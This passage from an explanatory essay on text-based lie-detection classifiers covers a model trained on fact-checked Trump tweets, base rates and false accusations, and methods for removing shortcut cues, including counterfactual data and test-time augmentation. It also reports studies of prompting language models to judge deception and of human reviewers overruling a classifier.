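One response to these differences is to train a classifier on a single person. *A Personal Model of Trumpery* does this for Donald Trump, using tweets he posted as president. The researchers took 469 tweets from February to April 2018 and labelled each one incorrect if the *Washington Post* had found a factual error in it, and correct otherwise. Of 103 word categories and symbols, 36 differed significantly between the two groups, and a logistic regression kept 13 of them.

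They tested this model on 484 tweets from the preceding three months. It was 74% accurate, slightly worse than calling every tweet correct, which would have been right 77% of the time. It was better at ranking tweets, rating an incorrect tweet as more suspicious than a correct one 79% of the time. Of the 168 tweets it flagged, 76 were incorrect and 92 were correct.

Exclamation marks were more frequent in correct tweets (5.1 per 100 words) than in incorrect ones (2.8), although they had been a sign of lying in the future plans. In the preprint of *A Personal Model of Trumpery*, future words were also more frequent in correct tweets (1.8 compared with 1.2). This difference is less certain because it was significant only before correction for the number of tests, and the published version does not include it among the significant results. Neither category is among the 13 in the published model.

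The labels could explain the future words. The *Washington Post* did not mark statements about the future as incorrect, so a tweet that only promised something counted as correct. Opinions and unverifiable claims did too. Exclamation marks may have a similar explanation if many of them came from thanks and congratulations, which contain nothing to check. The correct tweets also had more religious words and more positive emotion, as such messages would. The model may therefore be partly separating greetings from factual claims. Comparing only tweets that contain a checkable claim would test this.

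The researchers acknowledge that an incorrect tweet is not necessarily a lie, but they argue that an honest mistake should not affect wording, so the differences they found suggest that many of the incorrect tweets were deliberate. They overlook the effect of topic on wording. A president who sincerely misunderstands trade figures will make more mistakes in tweets about trade, and those tweets will contain more words about money. Money words did predict error in the model. The model's accuracy disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels, which rules out chance but not an effect of topic.

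### What a personal baseline is worth

The researchers compared their model with 24 others based on LIWC categories from earlier studies. The best of these was 69% accurate on the new tweets, five percentage points below the personal model, and word count alone reached 64%. But the researchers had refitted the weights of every model to Trump's tweets, so all the models were partly personal. The five-point gap therefore measures the value of choosing categories to suit one person, not how much worse a classifier trained on other people would have done.

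The simple model used above gives a rough idea of what a baseline could add. Suppose an analyst has n honest texts by a person and subtracts that person's average score from the score of each new statement. Then

accuracy = Φ(D ÷ (2 × √((1 − s) × (1 + 1 ÷ n))))

With a D of 0.58 and an s of one half, accuracy is 61% with either no comparison text or one. It rises to 65% with ten and can't exceed 66% however many are used. A single comparison text would still spread the errors more fairly, because people with an unusual vocabulary would have the same average false positive rate as everyone else, 39%, instead of 72%.

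This kind of correction needs no known lies, but the comparison texts must be honest and of the same type as the new statement. Tweets would be a poor baseline for a police interview. The correction also can't show whether a particular person says "I" more or less often when lying. That requires labelled lies, and building the Trump model took almost 16,000 words of tweets that a newspaper had fact-checked. Few other people have a public record like that, and an employer or border officer is unlikely to have one for the person they are assessing.

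### How many accusations are right

All of these error rates have worse consequences when lies are rare. In the study of future plans, where about half of the statements were lies, the best model caught 77.7% of them and cleared 62.9% of the honest statements. If q is the share of lies among the statements a classifier checks,

share of accusations that are right = (lies caught × q) ÷ (lies caught × q + false positive rate × (1 − q))

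If 5% of 1,000 statements are lies, the model correctly labels 39 of the 50 lies, but it also labels 352 of the 950 honest statements as lies. Only about one in ten of the 391 statements it labels as lies actually are.

"Truthful" verdicts are more reliable, but mainly because most statements are truthful. About 98% of the statements the model labels truthful would be so, compared with 95% of all statements. For half of the statements it labels deceptive to be lies, either a third of all statements would have to be lies, or the false positive rate would have to fall from 37% to about 4%.

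The Trump model looks better partly because errors were common in his tweets. Of the new tweets, 23% were incorrect, as were 45% of those the model flagged as incorrect. If only 5% of the new tweets had been incorrect, about 13% of the flagged tweets would have been incorrect at the same hit and false positive rates.

Accusations would also be less reliable against some groups than others. If 5% of statements were deceptive, the error rates implied for the American and Indian essays would make 13% of accusations against American writers right, compared with 6% against Indian writers. Accusing Indian writers at random would be right 5% of the time.

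## What reduces these errors, and what it costs

Better data can stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. It helps much less with honest people who write the way liars really do, because the classifier misjudges them when the cues themselves are weak. Personal baselines help some of these people, but in the earlier example the baselines raised accuracy only from 61% to at most 66%.

### Collecting lies and truths in the same way

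The direct remedy for shortcuts is to recruit liars and truth-tellers from the same group, give them the same topics and instructions, and ideally have each person write both a lie and a truth.

Matching makes results look worse. The average accuracy of 74.4% that Loconte and colleagues report corresponds to a distance of 1.31 standard deviations between lies and truths. If genuine cues alone gave a distance of 0.58, independent shortcuts alone would give 1.17, because the squares of the two distances add up to the square of the total. Removing every shortcut would then lower accuracy to 61%. But on new data where the shortcuts no longer separate lies from truths, the original classifier would be right only 55% of the time, because the shortcut features would add noise to its score. A classifier trained on matched data would stay at 61%. A team that tests only on its own data therefore has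 little reason to match it.

Matched data can be collected at modest cost. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* reports spending about €1,200 on 804 English texts, or about €1.50 each. But it found no significant word cues in these texts, so matching may leave almost nothing to detect, at least in short persuasive texts with low stakes.

### Training on many datasets

If a word indicates lying in one dataset and honesty in another, a model trained on both is less likely to rely on it. The Deception Archive, which Borgese and colleagues released in November 2026, makes such training easier by putting its 41 datasets into one format. They looked for 134 datasets but found no download for 88, and only three of the authors they wrote to supplied data. The archive also keeps participant identifiers, so researchers can avoid putting the same person's texts in both the training and test data.

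The datasets range from 62 to 108,688 statements, with a median of 1,492. The largest supplies 28% of all statements, so a model trained on the whole archive without weighting would learn disproportionately from it. English makes up 95.5% of the statements, and outright fabrication is the main type of deception in 30 of the datasets.

Pooling datasets can also create a shortcut. Suppose a researcher combines 1,000 court statements, 80% of them lies, with 1,000 reviews, 20% of them lies. A model that can only tell court statements from reviews can be right 80% of the time. Giving lies and truths equal weight within each dataset removes this shortcut. Pooling doesn't remove a shortcut that most of the datasets share, such as liars describing assigned events while honest people describe events they chose.

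Loconte and colleagues propose training a "foundation model of deception" on all the available data, which researchers could then adapt to particular tasks. So far the gains from combining datasets look small. Adding opinions and memories to the training data raised FLAN-T5's accuracy on statements about future plans by less than one point. More data can help only if some cues correlate with deception in the same direction across datasets, and most of the categories that Velutharambath and Klinger compared did not.

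### Rewriting statements to break a link

Researchers can also edit texts so that a word no longer predicts the label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to reverse the opinion in film reviews while changing as little else as possible. A neural network trained on the original reviews was right on 79.3% of the originals but only 55.7% of the edited versions. When it was trained on both, it was right on 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions, and mentions of a film's genre stopped predicting whether the review was favorable. Each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

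Wang and Culotta (2020) automated the editing in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. They replaced the words that carry the label's meaning with their opposites and reversed the label. Adding these texts to the training data raised accuracy on human-edited texts by 12% to 25%.

Training on such edits can also make a model rely too much on the edited features and neglect other useful evidence. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) sorted edits to sentence pairs by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. After training on edits that only inserted words, it classified 79% of new insertion edits correctly, compared with 75% for a model trained on ordinary examples. On edits that changed a negation, it scored 55%, compared with 69% for the ordinary model.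 Joshi and He also prove that, in a simple linear model where shortcuts and genuine features are equally strong, editing can do more harm than good if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

An editor can reverse the opinion in a film review by changing its words, but can't turn an honest statement into a lie that way, because the same sentence, such as "I'm going to Ben's wedding on Saturday", can be honest from one writer and a lie from another. Edits for lie detection therefore have to keep the label and change the suspected shortcut, for example by rewriting honest plans without future words and still labelling them truthful.

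Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, did something similar with medical notes. They wanted a classifier that could predict a diagnosis regardless of which caregiver wrote the note, so they simulated changes of caregiver in the training data. The resulting classifier was more accurate on new data than those trained with other methods for ignoring such differences. A researcher could try the same with the hotel reviews by rewriting the fakes in the style of TripAdvisor regulars and the honest reviews in the style of paid writers.

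A newer method leaves the trained model alone and edits the statement it has to judge. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, produce one version of a text for each value of a known shortcut, run the model on every version and average the results:

final probability = weight₁ × probability for version 1 + weight₂ × probability for version 2 + …

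Suppose "Hilton" appears in 60% of the fake reviews in the training data and 40% of the honest ones. If a review is otherwise equally likely to be fake or honest, the word raises the probability of a fake to 60%, and its absence lowers it to 40%. Averaging the predictions for the review with and without the word gives 50%, whether or not the reviewer wrote it. Matton and colleagues prove that, if the editing changes nothing else, averaging with fixed weights ranks texts as well as the best possible classifier that ignores the shortcut, although the probabilities may be off. In tests on two text datasets and six language models, their full procedure often performed nearly as well as models trained on balanced data.

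The user has to identify the shortcut first, which is the hard part with lies. Ordinary paraphrasing also made ModernBERT miss 35% of the lies it had previously detected, so an edited statement may get a different verdict for reasons unrelated to "Hilton".

### Changing what the program counts

Dropping content categories such as leisure and religion takes little effort and keeps a classifier from relying on some topic cues, but it isn't enough. Newman and colleagues dropped such categories and standardized the remaining rates within each experiment, and their equations still did no better than chance on new topics.

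Whether to drop a doubtful category depends on how likely it is to reverse direction. A classifier with five independent cues, each with an effect size of 0.26, is 61% accurate if all of them keep their direction and 57% accurate if one reverses. Without the doubtful cue, it is 60% accurate either way. Dropping the cue improves expected accuracy if the chance of a reversal is more than about one in four. This is a reason to drop most pronoun and emotion categories when the classifier will be used on an unfamiliar kind of statement.

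Another method, the verifiability approach from interview research, is to count details that somebody could check. The idea is that honest people offer such details because they want to be cleared, while liars avoid them because they might be caught. Loconte and colleagues cite a pooled difference of 0.49 for verifiable details, equivalent to 59.7% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for a typical single word category. About 40% of honest statements would still be misclassified as lies.

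The approach behind that figure typically relies on people to read each statement. A program can approximate specific details by counting named entities, such as people, places and dates, as Kleinberg and others did in a 2017 study cited by Kleinberg and Verschuere. But "I walked through Paris thinking about Anna" contains two named entities and little that anyone could check, while "I paid by card at the shop downstairs" contains none, even though the payment may have left a bank record.

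Counting details also moves the risk of false accusation to honest people who write briefly. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to explain their verdicts and read 86 explanations in which Llama 3.1 cited the presence or lack of specific detail in a hotel review. Llama called all 67 reviews that lacked detail fake, including 13 honest ones, and accepted 19 detailed reviews, seven of which were fake. When it cited vagueness in people's descriptions of someone they knew, it was wrong about 11 of 16. The model gave its verdict before its reason, so those reasons may not have produced the verdicts. They still show how honest people can be wrongly accused when vagueness and lying go together less reliably than the theory predicts.

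### What more powerful models have gained

Loconte and colleagues' October 2026 meta-analysis is the most complete comparison of methods. They coded 6,136 classifiers from 289 reports and pooled the 3,653 that reported enough information. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for data in which half the statements are lies. They then estimated how accuracy changes with each choice of method while holding the others constant.

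| Choice | Compared with | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of words and phrases | counted features such as LIWC's | +3.1 |
| Embeddings (learned numerical representations) | counted features such as LIWC's | +1.5 |
| Combinations of several kinds of feature | counted features such as LIWC's | +3.9 |
| Transformer-based models such as BERT | statistical models such as logistic regression | +3.5 |
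| Large language models | statistical models such as logistic regression | −1.2 |
| Testing on a different dataset | cross-validation within one dataset | −4.7 |
| Labels from an experiment, impossible to check | labels that someone can check | +5.7 |
| Data from online experiments | data from offline experiments | +18.5 |

The gains from newer methods are small, and simple word frequencies did slightly better than embeddings. But researchers did not assign methods to datasets at random. BERT-type models nearly always use embeddings, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of the model from that of the embeddings. The embeddings category also includes large language models, which researchers mostly prompted rather than trained, and their weaker results may hide an advantage of embeddings in other models.

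The largest differences are the least certain. For labels that researchers inferred from weak indicators, the analysis predicts an accuracy of 13%, far below chance. Loconte and colleagues warn that almost all of these data came from naturally occurring online texts, so the effect of the labels is mixed up with the effect of the source. The same problem could affect the 18.5-point gap between online and offline experiments. The confidence interval for offline experiments runs from 45% to 76%.

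The 74.4% figure probably overstates how well these classifiers work. A quarter of the reports used the hotel reviews, in which honest and fake texts came from different websites. The 4.7-point loss on different data is also an average, and accuracy sometimes fell to chance when models were tested on a new kind of lie. Where one label makes up 90% of the data, the average classifier is 83.6% accurate, less than the 90% it would get by always choosing that label.

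Scoring statements by hand reaches 70% to 71% accuracy, and Loconte and colleagues see a ceiling at 70% to 75%. They argue that where an opaque model adds little or nothing, courts and airports should prefer simple features that connect to a theory of lying, even at some loss of accuracy. Their argument is sound but limited. An honest nurse who knows that motion verbs counted against her can point out that her job involves walking, but this transparency doesn't make the verdict more accurate, and liars could use published weights to learn which words to avoid.

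### Asking a language model

A language model that follows instructions needs no training on labelled lies, so it might avoid the shortcuts in a particular dataset. Miah and colleagues compared prompting with training, using courtroom testimony, descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked, and hotel reviews. The prompts included up to ten labelled examples. The table gives the accuracy of each model's best version.

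| Model | Trials (121 clips) | Descriptions of people (320) | Hotel reviews (1,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1, prompted | 71.7% | 57.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1, trained | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2, prompted | 71.7% | 55.1% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 2, trained | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |

Training raised Llama's accuracy by 29 points on the hotel reviews and by less than one point on the descriptions. More training data explains part of this difference, and the reviews' different origins may also contribute. When Miah and colleagues searched for the ten labelled texts most similar to a fake review, about seven were also fake. For the other two datasets, only about half of the similar texts had the same label, as expected by chance.

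In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, adding similar labelled examples to the prompt raised F1 to at least 0.7 on two older datasets but did not help on the matched ones. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step made them label more statements as lies, including more honest ones. The larger models mostly kept labelling statements as truthful.

Psychological theory has not helped much either. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, passages from the main publications on seven theories. The models judged 700 statements from five datasets, producing 39,200 verdicts. They were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them. Even without the passages, the instructions summarized the theory's core principles, so this comparison measures only the value of the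 extra reading, not of theory itself.

The choice of theory had a large effect on how many statements the models labeled truthful, with 32% under the verifiability approach and 88% under Levine's truth-default theory. If half the statements were lies, the models must have mislabeled at least 36% of the honest statements under the verifiability approach and detected at most 24% of the lies under truth-default theory. Accuracy varied much less, from 51% to 59%, and was highest for a theory that honest accounts contain more details and complications.

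None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. A stronger model might detect contradictions or impossible claims that word counts miss, but this would help only with lies that contain them.

### Withholding a verdict

Users can reduce errors without improving the classifier by not acting on uncertain results. Kleinberg and Verschuere report how often their LIWC-based random forest was right when its estimated probability of a lie was close to 50%. We can estimate its accuracy on the other cases by subtracting these from the full set of 325 future plans.

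| No verdict if the probability is between | Statements without a verdict | Accuracy on those statements | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% and 52% | 27 (8%) | 50% | 70% |
| 45% and 55% | 101 (31%) | 56% | 74% |
| 40% and 60% | 180 (55%) | 62% | 77% |

Raising accuracy from 69% to 77% therefore means giving no answer about more than half of the people. The gain is similar in the model with five genuine cues. Withholding a verdict whenever the estimated probability of lying is between 40% and 60% would leave about half of the statements undecided and raise accuracy on the rest from 61% to 68%. The share of all honest statements called lies would fall from 39% to 16%.

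This helps with overlap errors near the cutoff. It does little about shortcuts, which can produce wrong verdicts with high confidence. For example, a classifier that treats "Christmas" as proof of honesty would confidently clear a liar who uses the word. The benefit also depends on what happens to people the classifier leaves undecided. If an airport questions all of them, honest travelers whom the classifier would have narrowly cleared are worse off.

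### Letting people overrule the classifier

Having a person make the decision seems a natural safeguard, because people can use knowledge that word counts don't capture. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveler planning to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which the Underground doesn't serve. They had 586 people judge the same 325 plans. About three people judged each plan in each condition. One group worked without the classifier. The others saw a slider set to the classifier's probability, which they could move either freely or by at most ten points.

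| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies recognized | Honest statements recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

People who could overrule the classifier did almost exactly as badly as people who had never seen its verdict. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's data, the judges reversed 53% of the classifier's correct verdicts (114 of 215) and 54% of its wrong ones (51 of 95), so whether it was right had practically no bearing on whether they overruled it. They did no better on the uncertain cases, where human help might have been most useful. When the classifier's probability was between 40% and 60%, judges who could freely overrule it were 55% accurate, while the classifier alone was 62% accurate.

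The ten-point limit reduced false accusations from 40% of honest statements to 26%, but the combined ratings ranked the statements no better than the classifier did. The judges had mainly moved the ratings toward "truthful". The researchers could probably have achieved much the same without paying any judges, by requiring a higher probability before calling a statement a lie.

The judges had no training in verbal cues and no explanation of the classifier's verdict, and they couldn't question the writer or check the plan. An investigator with a booking record would be in a better position to judge. Loconte and colleagues also note that in other settings people follow an algorithm too readily. In that case, human review would leave the algorithm's errors in place.

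### When honest people and liars write alike

Even if a classifier used no shortcuts, liars and truth-tellers would still overlap in their word use. Using the five genuine cues, it would catch only 14% of lies if false accusations were limited to 5% of honest statements, and cleaner data cannot improve this trade-off.

Reducing the overlap requires evidence that the original statement does not contain, which a different kind of interview can provide. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which techniques that make lying more demanding or encourage people to say more had an accuracy of 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. These techniques require an interviewer to spend time with each person, and usually someone to score the answers. Many studies of such manual methods were small and tested their scoring rules on the same statements used to set them, so the advantage is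 probably smaller in practice.
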